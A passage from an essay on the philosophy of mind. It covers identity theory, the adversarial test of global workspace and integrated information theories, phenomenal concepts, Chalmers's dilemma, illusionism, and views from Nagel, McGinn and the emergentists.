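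The identity theorist can beg the question too. Suppose one of the historians doubts that Twain was Clemens, and a colleague tells her that she can't ask how it could be true because identities have no explanation. This doesn't help her, because she is asking whether Twain was Clemens at all. The same goes for anyone who doubts that pain is C-fibre firing. The reply gives them no reason to think the identity is true. It shows only that if the identity is true, there is nothing further to explain, so a materialist can be right without explaining how pain could be C-fibre firing.

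### Can identities explain anything?

The usual reason for believing an identity is that it explains things. Block, for example, says we should accept identities between mental states and brain states because they give us explanations that we would not otherwise have. Physicists can explain why slowing down H2O molecules makes them form a lattice, but to explain why cooling water makes it freeze, we also need to know that water is H2O, that temperature is average molecular energy and that freezing is the forming of a lattice. Similarly, to explain why pain makes people pull their hands away, we need to know that pain is a brain state.

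Kim came to doubt that identities add anything to an explanation. If we already know why slower molecules form a lattice, he argued, the identities only let us describe the same fact in other words. Block answers that whether we have explained something depends on how we describe it. Someone could know that a lattice formed without knowing that anything froze, and could understand why the lattice formed without understanding why the water froze. Kim also denies that identities explain correlations, though in 1966 he said that they answer our questions about them. His denial is understandable, because if pain is C-fibre firing, there are not two things to be correlated.

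Morris thinks Block's answer shows how identities *could* explain, but not that they provide the best explanation, which would require comparing them with the alternatives. He also finds a tension in the identity theorist's position. "Water is water" is trivial and can't help explain why ponds freeze, so if "water is H2O" does help, it must tell us more. But then why can't we ask for an explanation of it? Identity theorists say that necessary truths have no explanations, but mathematicians explain necessary truths all the time. And if "pain is C-fibre firing" can serve as a step in an explanation, we should be able to explain one identity by others. For example, we could explain why Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens by saying that Mark Twain is Samuel Langhorne and Samuel Langhorne is Samuel Clemens.

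Morris concedes that this is not a very deep explanation. He wants to show that identity theorists shouldn't say that questions about identities make no sense, and he thinks they lose little by giving up that claim. They may even gain from it, because if it makes sense to ask for an explanation of *any* identity, being able to ask for one about pain is no sign that the identity is false. Levine would have to show that people who ask about pain want to know more than people who ask about water. He probably can, since a third name for the same thing wouldn't satisfy anyone who asks why pain is C-fibre firing.

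The dispute over the word "explain" matters less than it seems. Whether the historians' discovery explains the coincidence or shows that there never was one, no amazing coincidence remains, and this counts in favour of the discovery. But a dualist's law connecting C-fibre firing with pain would also remove the coincidence, so preferring the identity still requires Smart's argument from simplicity or the causal argument.

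Correlations do not settle which identity is true either, as Levine pointed out about the hydraulic aliens. Scientists can rule out some candidates by finding situations in which one candidate state occurs without another. Neuroscientists have recently tried this on a large scale, with vision instead of pain.

### An experiment designed by rivals

In April 2025, *Nature* published *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), which reports a test of two leading theories. Supporters of both theories helped to design the test, in what the paper calls an "adversarial collaboration". Before anyone collected data, they and a group of neutral researchers registered the predictions, what would count as passing or failing, and how they would interpret each outcome. The neutral researchers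 then ran the experiments and analysed the results.

One of the theories was global workspace theory, whose supporters give the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, an important role in broadcasting information. The other was integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed in 2004. On this theory, a system is conscious to the extent that it has causal power over itself as a whole, beyond the power that its parts have separately. A number called Φ (phi) measures the amount. The theory's supporters expect the human brain's most integrated network to be mainly at the back.

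The 256 participants looked at pictures of faces and objects, letters, and meaningless shapes that resembled letters. Each image faced left, right or forwards, and stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Participants had to spot particular targets, such as one specific face, so only some kinds of image mattered to the task in each block. This helped separate brain activity that goes with seeing from activity that goes with doing the task. The researchers used three methods of recording the brain because each has weaknesses. They scanned 120 people with functional MRI, which is good at locating activity, and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which is good at timing it. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls.

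| Question | Integrated information theory predicted | Global workspace theory predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is there information about what the person sees? | Mostly at the back, with nothing added by the prefrontal cortex | In the prefrontal cortex as well | The kind of image showed up in both places, but which way it faced showed up reliably only at the back |
| What happens while the image stays on the screen? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | The prefrontal cortex responds briefly when the image appears and again when it disappears | Some lasting activity at the back, and a prefrontal response when the image appeared but not when it disappeared |
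| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts | The prefrontal cortex and areas specialised for faces or objects, briefly | The measure chosen in advance supported neither theory |

In the patients with electrodes, a computer program used activity at the back of the brain to classify whether someone was looking at a face or an object, with more than 95% accuracy. With prefrontal activity, its accuracy was about 70%, where guessing would give 50%. Adding the prefrontal recordings to those from the back did not improve accuracy. Of 657 electrodes at the back, 25 showed activity that tracked how long the image lasted. Global workspace theory predicts a pair of prefrontal responses, one when the image appears and one when it disappears, but none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed this pair. This is a problem for the theory because the screen going blank clearly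 changes what someone experiences, and the same analysis did find paired responses in visual areas.

The worst result for integrated information theory was the lack of lasting synchrony at the back of the brain. Using an additional measure that was not part of the official test, the researchers found brief connections both within the back of the brain and between the back and front, which fits global workspace theory better. However, only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that mattered for integrated information theory's prediction, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, so the comparison was uneven.

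Ferrante and colleagues declined to say which theory the results favored. Integrated information theorists say the results support their view that the back of the brain is enough for consciousness, but global workspace theorists have published a different interpretation.

Tests like this can count against specific claims about where and when the activity that goes with experience occurs, but they test the theories' core ideas only indirectly. Ferrante and colleagues point out that a theorist could give up the claim about the prefrontal cortex and keep the workspace, or look for the integrated network somewhere else. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, add that competing theories often make the same prediction, so a failure counts against several of them at once and does not decide between them. For example, some higher-order theories also hold that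 the prefrontal cortex supplies what we see. Because the participants saw every image clearly, failed predictions were hard to excuse, but the experiment could not compare seeing with not seeing. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test the two theories in monkeys and mice.

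Even a perfect match between brain activity and what people saw would have been compatible with both dualism and identity theory. But identity theorists still need such experiments to find out which brain state pain is.

### Matching structures

Levine complained that identifying an experience with a brain process seems arbitrary, because nothing about the process that goes with seeing a cucumber fits the look of a cucumber better than the look of an apple. Tononi's group tries to answer this kind of complaint. In *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026) say that any theory that starts from physics will end in a "brute identity", as the identity theories of the 1950s did. They propose to start from experience instead, by describing its structure, working out what causal structure would match it part by part, and only then looking for that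 causal structure in the brain.

Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026), in *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*, apply the method to the experience of space. They argue that the extendedness of space is itself a feeling that needs explaining, though people tend to think of space as a neutral background on which colours and shapes appear. When we look at a blank wall, we can pick out regions of any size, which they call spots. Spots contain smaller spots. Neighbouring spots can overlap, and the overlap is also a spot. Two overlapping spots together form a larger spot that contains both and nothing else. Without these relations, they say, space would not feel continuous.

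Suppose five simple units, A to E, are in a row, each connected to its neighbours in both directions. On integrated information theory, a group of units counts as a part of the structure only if dividing it in two always loses information about what it will do. BCD counts because any division cuts a connection, but A and C alone don't, because no connection joins them. The groups that count are therefore the 15 unbroken stretches of the row, out of 31 possible groups. These stretches overlap and combine as spots do. BC and CD overlap at C, which is also a stretch, and together they make up BCD. The parts of a two-dimensional grid are related in the same way as spots in a two-dimensional visual field, and parts of the visual cortex are wired roughly like a grid.

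For the feeling of time passing, the units form a chain in which each influences only the next. In the row, the group CDE has its causes and effects in the same units, but in the chain they lie in different sets of units, DE and CD, which gives the chain a direction. Grasso and colleagues hold that moments of experience also point away from themselves, in a way that places do not.

In *Integrated information theory*, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) criticise much of the theory but call this a notable achievement and say that no other major theory has anything like it. It does seem to be progress in explaining why an experience feels one way and not another. If a grid and a chain both have experiences, we now have a reason to expect the grid's to be spatial and the chain's to be temporal. A sceptic may still wonder how independent the description of the experience is from the mathematics.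 Few people looking at a wall would say, unprompted, that each spot "points to" itself, and a researcher who already knows what the mathematics predicts may find it easier to notice such things.

Barrett and colleagues also explain why the identity the theory proposes is far from checkable. Calculating Φ requires knowing how a system's next state depends on its present state alone. In brains, as they are usually modelled, the next state also depends on earlier states, so Φ is undefined for them. Nobody has computed it for any real physical system. The best evidence for the theory comes from experiments in which researchers send a magnetic pulse into the brain and measure how complex the response is. The response is reliably simpler in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, and doctors have used the method to assess patients with brain injuries. But Barrett and colleagues compare it to judging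 a country's standard of living by its GDP, which is informative but doesn't approximate the standard of living. The results support a "weak" version of the theory, on which integration helps to explain consciousness in brains, as much as the "strong" version, on which experience is identical with the structure.

On the strong version, a grid structure is enough for an experience of space, so a large grid of inactive logic gates has one. Barrett and colleagues accept this, and say the grid would experience an empty space in which nothing happens, not even the passing of time. Many people will think that the grid experiences nothing. The match between the structures doesn't show that they are wrong, because we can infer from it only what the grid's experience would be like if it had one. Tononi's group answers the question of why there is any experience by taking experience as the starting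 point, so a materialist who borrows their method for matching structures still needs another answer.

The method also works best on experiences that people can take apart by attending to them. Redness does not seem to have parts. Hendren and colleagues suspect that a colour corresponds to the structure of a small, densely connected group of cells, but they admit that this is a placeholder. They hope to fill it in using studies in which people judge how alike colours look. One such study collected judgements about 93 colours, and researchers have used the results to line up one person's colours with another's without assuming that red matches red. But knowing how colours relate to one another, such as that red is more like orange than like blue, may not be enough to say what red is. The mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928 that if all we know about some things is that *some* relations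 among them have a certain pattern, we know very little, because almost any collection of the right size fits that description. Hendren and colleagues reply that each colour must have a structure of its own, from which its likeness to other colours follows. They have not yet found such a structure for any colour, and they list pain alongside colour among the experiences that are hardest to take apart.

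## Could the gap lie in how we think about experience?

Levine thinks it always makes sense to ask how pain and C-fibre firing could be one thing, and so he suspects that they are distinct. Many materialists agree that the question always makes sense, but they attribute this to the way people think about their own experiences. They hold that pain and C-fibre firing are a single brain process, and that people have two very different concepts of it. If so, we should expect the identity to seem mysterious even though it is true.

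### Mary sees red

The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson supplied the standard example in 1982. As Tye, in *Theory of Phenomenal Concepts*, retells it, Mary is a colour scientist, imprisoned since birth in a black-and-white room, who has all the physical information about colour and colour vision. She knows which wavelengths a tomato reflects and what happens in the eyes and brain of someone looking at it, but not what it is like to see red. Then she gets out, sees a tomato and makes an important discovery. The knowledge argument against materialism goes roughly like this:

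1. Before her release, Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision.
2. When she first sees red, she learns a new fact about colour vision.
3. So some facts about colour vision are not physical.

Unlike the zombie argument, the knowledge argument doesn't depend on inferring what is possible from what people can conceive. Lewis would reject the second premise, because he thinks that people who have a new experience gain abilities, not information. Jackson later became a materialist and tried to explain why people wrongly think that Mary learns a new fact.

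Other materialists find it hard to deny that Mary learns something, but they think she may be learning an old fact in a new way. Suppose a historian knows where Samuel Clemens was born but has never heard the name "Mark Twain". If she later reads that Mark Twain was born there, she acquires a new belief, but she already knew the fact that makes it true. On this view, Mary lacked a phenomenal concept while she was in her room. A phenomenal concept is a way of thinking about an experience in terms of how it feels, and people normally can't acquire one without having had the experience.

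Materialists who want to show that the argument fails try to explain what phenomenal concepts are, and why people who have them would find a gap between brain and experience even if none existed. In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, Chalmers (2006) says this may be the most attractive option for a materialist. If it worked, materialists might still have no physical explanation of experience, but they would have "the next best thing", a physical explanation of why there seems to be a gap.

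### What is a phenomenal concept?

Loar compared phenomenal concepts to the concepts people use to recognise things. A hiker may recognise a kind of cactus as "one of those" without knowing its name or anything about its biology. A botanist may think of the same species in terms of its genes. Both concepts pick out the same species, but the hiker picks it out by its look, which is a different property from belonging to that species. Max Black's objection to the identity theory rests on this pattern.

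Loar thought that phenomenal concepts were an exception. When someone recognises a pain as one of *those*, they identify it by how it feels, which is the property they are thinking about, and not by some sign that pains happen to give off. If that property is also C-fibre firing, then the two concepts pick out one property, and the dualist has no second property to appeal to. But nobody could get from one concept to the other by reasoning, because one is a capacity to recognise something and the other belongs to a theory. The identity would therefore look arbitrary even to someone who knew all the neuroscience.

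In *Brian Loar on Physicalism and Phenomenal Concepts*, Polcyn (2007) objects that Loar does not explain why the two concepts should refer to the same thing. This seems right, because Loar shows at most that they could. A materialist needs something else, such as the causal argument, to show that they do.

Papineau suggested in a 2002 book that phenomenal concepts work a bit like quotation marks. The phrase "the word 'dog'" contains the word it refers to. Similarly, he proposed, someone can think of an experience by forming a mental term such as "the experience: ___" and filling the blank with the experience itself or a version of it recreated in imagination.

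In *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts*, Papineau admits a problem with this account. After seeing a red rose, Mary can surely think, "I am not now having that experience, nor imagining it," and be right. But if she could think of the experience only by having or imagining it, this thought would be false whenever she had it.

He now models phenomenal concepts on the concepts people form by perceiving things. Someone who sees an unfamiliar bird stores a kind of sensory template. Seeing the bird again or imagining it reactivates the template, and the person gradually attaches facts about the bird to it. Unlike the word "that", which picks out different things on different occasions, the template continues to stand for the same bird. This account does not require people to have or recreate an experience whenever they think about it, so it allows for Mary's thought.

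Balog (2012), in *In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, holds that in the basic cases, the concept of an experience contains the experience itself. When someone attends to a pain they are having and thinks about it, the pain is literally part of the thought, and the thought is about pain because the pain is part of it. A thought about water, by contrast, doesn't have to contain water. People can also think about past pains, or other people's, but Balog holds that this ability depends on the basic cases.

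She uses this account to explain why zombies are conceivable. A thought about one's own pain does not pick out the pain by a description, such as "whatever makes people wince", so nobody can check whether anything in a physical description of the world fits. She explains the explanatory gap similarly. Someone who attends to a pain learns something substantial, what the pain is like, without learning anything about its causes and effects. So it is not surprising that more information about causes and effects fails to explain what the pain is like. All this would be true even if the pain were a brain state.

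### Materialists who think like dualists

Papineau thinks phenomenal concepts exist, but he traces the gap to people's difficulty in believing that experiences are identical to brain states. He says that professed materialists have this difficulty too.

One of his reasons is that many people who insist they are not dualists say that brain processes "generate" experiences or "give rise to" them. This wording suggests that experiences are separate from brain processes, as smoke is separate from the fire that gives rise to it. We don't say that H2O gives rise to water, because water is H2O.

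Papineau's other reason is that zombies don't strike materialists as absurd. People who know that Cicero was Tully can make no sense of Cicero existing without Tully, because that would mean him existing without himself. But materialists who say that pain is C-fibre firing usually find nothing absurd, at first, in the firing happening without the pain. He concludes that they do not fully believe what they say. That may be too quick, since Loar or Balog could explain the same reaction by the kind of concepts involved, even in materialists who have no doubts about the identity. The way materialists talk seems to be better evidence for his diagnosis.

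Papineau argues that even if nearly everyone has an intuition that dualism is true, this is not evidence for dualism. Most dualists now accept causal closure, and he thinks this commits them to saying that experiences have no physical effects. Beliefs do have physical effects, such as making people say that there is an explanatory gap. So non-physical experiences could not cause the belief in dualism, and people would believe it just as readily if it were false. The argument works against dualists who think experience has no physical effects, but not against those who reject closure. Dualists who think that a movement can have both a physical and a mental cause would also have a reply.

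Papineau compares the intuition to the feeling that the ground is not moving, which persists in people who know that the earth goes round the sun. He also discusses several possible causes of the intuition.

The simplest explanation for the apparent gap is cultural. Christian theology and, until fairly recently, mainstream science took dualism for granted, and the philosopher Richard Rorty thought a community brought up on materialism would find nothing odd about how the mind relates to the brain. Papineau suspects the cause lies deeper, in how human minds work.

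The psychologist Paul Bloom has argued that infants are natural dualists because they have one mental system for understanding people and another for understanding physical objects. This would explain why stories in which two people swap bodies are so easy to follow. But people use the first system to think about all mental states, including beliefs that have no particular feel. You may believe that Jack stole the tarts even when you are not thinking about the theft, and Papineau doubts that anyone feels a strong urge to say such a belief must be non-physical.

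His own proposal is that people commit what he calls the antipathetic fallacy. Take the claim that the experience of seeing red is a certain kind of activity in V4, an area of the visual cortex. When people think about the experience, they are often imagining or looking at something red. When they think about activity in V4, they do neither, so the phrase "activity in V4" seems to leave out the experience and refer to something else. But people can refer to an experience without having it, so it is a mistake, though an understandable one, to conclude that the phrase doesn't refer to the experience.

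The philosopher Pär Sundström objected that, if this were the cause, people should react the same way to the claim that the experience of seeing red is John's most salient current experience. Here too, the phrase "the experience of seeing red" may call up an experience of red, while "John's most salient current experience" need not. But nobody thinks there must be two experiences.

Papineau replies that people may secretly fill in the right-hand side by imagining what John sees, or may not call up the experience for the left-hand side. Either is possible, but if he can assume whichever one his defence needs, the defence is hard to test without some independent sign of what people are imagining. He accepts that the question needs experiments.

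The American philosopher Andrew Melnyk suggested a different cause. On a popular view, people keep something like a mental file on each thing they know about, and they merge two files when they learn that the things are identical. Someone who discovers that Twain was Clemens puts everything she knew under either name into one file. Melnyk suggested that phenomenal concepts may depend on sensory parts of the brain and physical concepts on parts that deal with language, so that their files cannot merge. People who accepted that an experience was identical to a physical state would then still feel that something was wrong.

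This explanation might apply too widely. People also use their senses to think about redness and oiliness as properties of objects, yet few resist the idea that oiliness is a kind of surface structure. Melnyk answers that they do resist it, but attribute the difficulty to the *sensation* of oiliness, which returns them to the original puzzle. Papineau allows that several of these causes may operate together, and leaves psychologists to find out which.

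### Chalmers's dilemma

Chalmers argues that no account of phenomenal concepts can do what materialists want. Let C be the feature of human psychology meant to explain the gap. On Balog's account, for example, C is the fact that thoughts about pain have pains as parts. Physics would have to explain why people have C, and C would have to explain what Chalmers calls their epistemic situation. This includes whether their beliefs are true, how well justified they are, and whether they amount to substantial knowledge of the kind Mary gains.

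He asks whether a zombie would have C. Zombies only have to be conceivable for this purpose, and most materialists who appeal to phenomenal concepts accept that they are.

Suppose we can conceive of a zombie that lacks C. Then a full physical description of a person does not make clear why that person has C, just as it does not make clear why the person has experiences. This leaves a gap between the brain and phenomenal concepts that is no easier to explain than the gap between the brain and pain.

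Suppose instead that any zombie we can conceive of would have C. Imagine Zombie Mary leaving her room. She gains the ability to sort red things from green ones, and perhaps she can think, "I am in this state now." But, since she has no experiences, there seems to be nothing further for her to find out. She has C and lacks Mary's new knowledge, so C does not explain that knowledge. Chalmers summarises the argument roughly as follows:

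1. We can conceive of a physical duplicate of a person who does not share that person's epistemic situation.
2. This duplicate either lacks C or has it.
3. If it lacks C, physics does not explain C.
4. If it has C, C does not explain our epistemic situation.
5. So either physics does not explain C, or C does not explain our epistemic situation.

The argument depends most on the first premise. Chalmers supports it by imagining two zombies who disagree about whether they are conscious in a sense that goes beyond how they function. If two people had the same disagreement in the actual world, most of the materialists he is addressing would side with the one who says yes. But he thinks the zombie who says no would be right, so the other zombie has false beliefs that correspond to our true ones.

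He then applies the dilemma to particular accounts. Suppose an engineer built Papineau's quotational concept out of neurons by embedding a neural state in a mental term meaning "that state". If the engineer replaced the neural state with a silicon state that had the same causes and effects, the system would not notice, so it seems to know nothing about what the state is like in itself. If we assume from the start that the embedded state is an experience, the system might well know what the state is like, but then the account takes for granted what it was supposed to explain. He thinks Loar does this by assuming that experiences present themselves to us directly. Loar never says how a neural state could do that.

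Some philosophers have compared phenomenal concepts with words such as "now" and "here". Someone with a complete timetable of the universe might still not know what time it is now, and nobody concludes from this that the present moment is non-physical. But Chalmers points out that this kind of ignorance depends on one's own position. Mary might wonder whether *this* brain state of hers is such-and-such a state, though nobody else who knew all the objective facts could, whereas anyone who had never seen red could wonder what seeing a tomato is like for Mary, however much physics they knew.

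According to Chalmers, Levine came to a very similar conclusion. Accounts of phenomenal concepts rely either on a strong relation, such as direct acquaintance with one's experiences, which is hard to explain physically, or on a weak one, such as mentally pointing at a brain state, which doesn't explain what Mary learns. Balog's account depends on the idea that an experience is present *to the mind* because it is physically present in a thought. Levine objects that physical presence cannot explain presence to the mind. His objection seems reasonable, since any thought in a human brain involves calcium ions, but nobody becomes acquainted with calcium by thinking.

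### Replies to the dilemma

Chalmers reads Papineau as rejecting the first premise. On this reading, a silicon duplicate without consciousness would still know its own states in a way that matched our knowledge of ours. Instead of consciousness, it would have "schmonsciousness", which would play the same role in its life, and its beliefs about schmonsciousness would be true.

Chalmers answers that people who conceive of a zombie imagine a being with no inner life, not one whose inner life is different from theirs but just as rich. He seems to be right about that. But a materialist who thinks that knowing one's own states is a matter of how the brain tracks them has a reason to say that zombies would have such knowledge, whatever people imagine. Chalmers calls it question-begging to rely on such a theory here, because the case of Mary gives us reason to think that consciousness makes a difference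 to knowledge. The disagreement about knowledge has become much the same as the disagreement about experience.

Balog accepts nearly everything in the dilemma but disputes its significance. She says that we can describe C in physical terms, as an arrangement of neurons, or in phenomenal terms, as a pain that is part of a thought about pain. Physics explains C under the physical description, but C so described doesn't explain what Mary learns. Under the phenomenal description, C does explain what she learns, but we can't derive it from physics. If materialism is true, however, both descriptions are of the same fact, and on Balog's account we should expect a gap between them because one uses phenomenal concepts.

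Chalmers thinks this explanation is circular, because it uses phenomenal concepts to explain why phenomenal concepts seem inexplicable. Balog replies that he is in no better position, because he can rule out her account only by assuming that a gap in explanation shows a gap in reality, which she denies. She calls the result a stalemate, in which each side can defend its view from its own starting point, and says this is enough to make physicalism "a viable option".

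Chalmers says his argument is meant to show only that phenomenal concepts give no independent support to materialism, not that materialism is false. Balog mainly claims that materialism can survive the arguments against it. These claims are compatible. If both are right, a theory of phenomenal concepts is useful to people who already have a reason to be materialists, such as the causal argument, but will not persuade anyone else.

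In *The Rise and Fall of the Mind-Body Problem*, Balog goes further and suggests that physicalism and dualism may both be true, because they describe one reality using different concepts of property, law and possibility. She thinks no evidence could decide between them, since both sides expect the same correlations between physical and mental states and accept causal closure. However, they still seem to disagree about whether Kripke's God, after making the C-fibres, had to do anything more to produce pain, as dualists think he did.

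### Illusionism

Loar, Papineau and Balog all accept that Mary learns a truth about experience, which makes the dilemma hard to escape. Illusionists deny that she does. They think nothing has phenomenal properties as philosophers usually conceive them, meaning private, indescribable feels that people know directly. In their view, the task is to explain why people think otherwise. Daniel Dennett defended a view like this for decades, and the British philosopher Keith Frankish argued for it under the name "illusionism" in 2016. Few philosophers in the PhilPapers survey favoured eliminativism, the closest option on the list.

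Illusionists accept that people feel pain, in the sense that injury causes states that people hate and want to stop. They deny that these states have a further quality that explaining these causes and reactions would leave out. Frankish says that introspection misrepresents what goes on in the brain. Dennett compared consciousness to the icons on a computer screen, which help people use the machine without showing how it works. For example, there is nothing blue or folder-shaped inside the computer that matches a blue folder icon.

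Illusionism has a simple answer to Chalmers's dilemma. Illusionists only have to explain why people *believe* that they have phenomenal properties, and a zombie would have the corresponding beliefs. So C could be an ordinary feature of the brain and still explain everything illusionists need to explain. Chalmers agrees that a theory of phenomenal concepts might explain such beliefs, but says this would help only materialists who deny the gap.

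The most common objection is that an illusion is itself an experience. If it seems to someone that they are in agony, then surely that seeming feels like something. An optical illusion may mislead people about the lengths of two lines, but not about whether the lines *look* unequal.

Illusionists reply that this misunderstands what they mean by "seem". When they say that my pain seems to have an inner quality, they mean that my brain represents it as having one, which makes me judge and say that it does. This can happen even if the pain has no such quality. The reply is consistent, but illusionists can use only one of Chalmers's two senses of "represent", the one that involves no experience. Most people find it hard to believe that their own agony consists only of representation in that sense.

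Critics of illusionism also appeal to certainty. Chalmers says that Mary's belief that she is having a colour experience is justified "with something approaching Cartesian certainty", and many philosophers would say they are surer that they have such experiences than of any premise in an argument for illusionism. The illusionist can answer that a zombie would be equally sure, so feeling certain is not enough. I think a better answer would separate two claims. People may be certain that something they call pain is going on in them, yet be much less entitled to certainty about whether it has properties that no physical account could capture. But the more an illusionist concedes about the first claim, the closer the view comes to the ordinary materialism of someone like Papineau, who says pains are real and physical.

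Illusionism also raises a moral worry. Many people think suffering matters because of how it feels, so if nothing really feels like anything, it is hard to see why causing suffering is wrong. Illusionists usually reply that suffering matters because creatures in pain are distressed and desperate for it to stop, which illusionists accept. This reply may be enough, but it would mean that many people are wrong about why pain is bad.

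### Why do people think there is a problem?

Illusionists need to explain how the illusion arises. In 2018 Chalmers, who is not an illusionist, named a broader version of this task the meta-problem of consciousness, which is to explain why people think there is a hard problem. Scientists could in principle explain why people think and say this as they would any other behaviour, by finding the mechanisms responsible. Anyone can work on the meta-problem, whatever they believe about experience.

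Explaining why we talk about experience as we do might create a problem for people who believe in phenomenal properties. If neuroscientists could fully explain why Mary says, "So that's what red is like!" without ever mentioning what red is like, she would be right only by lucky coincidence. This argument resembles Papineau's about the intuition of dualism, but it threatens the belief in experience itself.

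Identity theorists have a good reply. If seeing red is a brain process, then an explanation that includes the brain process also includes the experience, under another name, and there is no coincidence. Dualists have a harder time. They can say that people know their experiences by direct acquaintance rather than through their effects, and Chalmers points out that dualists already accept basic mental features and can treat acquaintance as another one. However, this does not explain why what Mary says matches what she is acquainted with.

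Anthony Jack, Philip Robbins and Andreas Roepstorff argue that the hard problem is a cognitive illusion. They propose that people have a specialised system for thinking about phenomenal states, and that the apparent problem is a by-product of how the mind is organised. This partial answer is similar in spirit to the proposals of Bloom and Melnyk. It would explain why experience seems separate from the brain, but it does not establish that phenomenal properties are an illusion, because a materialist who believes in experience could accept the same explanation.

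It is also unclear how many people have the intuitions that need explaining. Papineau thinks the intuition of dualism is nearly universal, but the laypeople who answered questions about consciousness and digestion were divided, partly in line with their beliefs about the soul. That division fits a cultural explanation at least as well as one based on how all minds work.

In 2010 the philosophers Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery described a simple robot to philosophers and to people without training in philosophy. The untrained people tended to say that the robot could see red but not feel pain, while the philosophers tended to deny both. If people ordinarily thought of seeing red and feeling pain as equally a matter of phenomenal properties, the untrained group should have treated them alike. Rodrigo Díaz tested the meta-problem more directly in 2021 and reported that the intuition of a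 hard problem was not widespread.

These results count against the idea that everyone already finds experience mysterious. They count less against Papineau, who notes that people who have never thought about the mind and the brain are unlikely to have any intuitions about dualism. Most people might still easily form a dualist intuition once they ask how a pain could be a lot of neurons firing. A survey that first explained this question would test his view better, but it could also create the intuition it was meant to measure.

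### New concepts, or none

All of these proposals leave us with the concepts we already have, but Thomas Nagel thinks we need new ones. In his 1974 paper on what it is like to be a bat, he wrote that a solution, if there is one, lies in "the distant intellectual future". He did not conclude that physicalism was false. In a passage quoted in Closer to Truth's *Nagel's Mind and Cosmos*, he calls it "a position we cannot understand" because we have no idea how it might be true.

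Nagel (1998), in *Conceiving the Impossible and the Mind-Body Problem*, tries to describe what an answer would look like. The concept of a number rules out the number 379 having parents, so no research into the origins of numbers could show that it does. The concept of a mind can seem to rule out physical parts in the same way, but the concept of sound once seemed to rule them out too. Before anyone knew that sounds were waves, the suggestion that a sound had microscopic parts would have had no clear meaning. People could easily have mistaken this limit of their concept for proof that sounds could not have such parts.

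Nagel thinks that the apparent possibility of zombies comes from a limitation of the same kind. To imagine the taste of a cigar from the inside, he has to put himself in a state that resembles tasting one. If tasting a cigar necessarily involves a certain brain state, then his brain goes into a similar state whenever he imagines the taste, without his knowing it. So when he seems to imagine the taste without the brain state, he may not be succeeding. The exercise would feel the same to him whether or not the connection was necessary, so he can't use it to find out.

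This gives us reason to distrust the intuition but not to think it false, and Nagel wants to understand *how* the connection could be necessary. In *The Psychophysical Nexus* (Nagel 2002), he says that successful reductions depend on "upward entailment". The way H2O molecules move past one another entails, near enough, that water is liquid, and we can see why by thinking about how small things make up a large one. We have no similar way to get from facts about neurons to the taste of chocolate.

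He therefore hopes for a third concept, of something that entails both the experience and the brain activity without being just mental or just physical. This would have to be a theoretical concept, like that of an electromagnetic field, which scientists introduced because of what it explained. Joining the two existing concepts would not work.

Papineau would say that the evidence already supports identifying experiences with brain processes, and that there is nothing further to understand. Nagel disagrees. Even if the causal evidence makes us believe in the identity, he says, "we really shouldn't believe it unless we can understand it". That is too strict as a general rule, since people had good reason to believe that aspirin relieved pain long before anyone knew how. It is more reasonable when the claim is that two things are identical and we can't yet make sense of how they could be.

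Nagel's solution might not help materialists much, because the new concept would include subjectivity from the start. He says his position is not a form of physicalism, since he does not think a physical description of the world is complete. He also admits that we cannot yet imagine such a concept, which makes the proposal hard to assess.

He describes himself as close to the British philosopher Colin McGinn, "but without his pessimism". McGinn argued in 1989 that some property of the brain explains consciousness in a natural way, but that human beings can never grasp it. McGinn calls a kind of mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to that property. A monkey's mind is presumably closed to the idea of an electron, but electrons are still real and natural.

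McGinn's case depends on how people form concepts. Introspection teaches them about their experiences but not about the brain. When they look at the brain, with or without instruments, they learn about things arranged in space, and no such arrangement seems to explain a feeling. He also does not think they could infer the missing property as physicists inferred atoms, because they need only more physical properties to explain what they observe in a brain. To explain what they find by introspection, they would use only more concepts of experience.

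This is a real argument that no one *could* explain experience, not merely that no one has. Its weakest point is probably the claim about inference, because McGinn treats the two sources of evidence separately. The theory Nagel hopes for would have to explain what we observe in the brain and what we find by introspection together, and it might need a concept that neither would suggest alone.

Dennett objected that monkeys are a poor comparison, because a monkey understands questions about electrons no better than the answers, whereas people seem to understand the question about consciousness well enough to argue about it. McGinn can reply that being able to ask a question does not guarantee being able to answer it. That is true, and human minds very likely have some limits. But people have come to think of sound as a wave and space as curved, ideas their ancestors would have found senseless,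 and it is hard to show in advance that they will never make a similar advance in how they think about experience.

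## Can mental qualities emerge from matter that has none?

Nagel and McGinn both think that some fact about the brain would explain why brain activity comes with experience, if human beings could grasp it. Emergentists start from the more familiar fact that wholes often have properties that none of their parts have. No atom feels anything, and presumably no neuron does either, but on this view feeling appears when enough neurons interact in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* describes an emergent property as one that depends on the parts of a system but is also autonomous, something in its own right. This appeals to people who think dualism adds too much to the world and reductionism leaves too much out.

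The question is whether someone who knew everything about the parts could work out the properties of the whole. It isn't enough to say that wholes differ from their parts, since a deck of cards can be in order although a single card can't, and nobody finds this mysterious.

### Two kinds of emergence

Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, complains that people use the word "emergence" for two different things. A weakly emergent property is surprising given the principles that govern the parts, but one could in principle deduce it from them. Nobody could deduce a strongly emergent property, even in principle, however much they knew about the parts.

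His standard example of weak emergence is the Game of Life, played on a grid of live and dead squares. At each step, a live square stays live only if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead square comes to life only if exactly three are. None of the rules is about movement, but a pattern of five live squares called a glider reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps, so it seems to move across the grid. Most people don't expect this, but anyone can check on squared paper that it follows from the rules.

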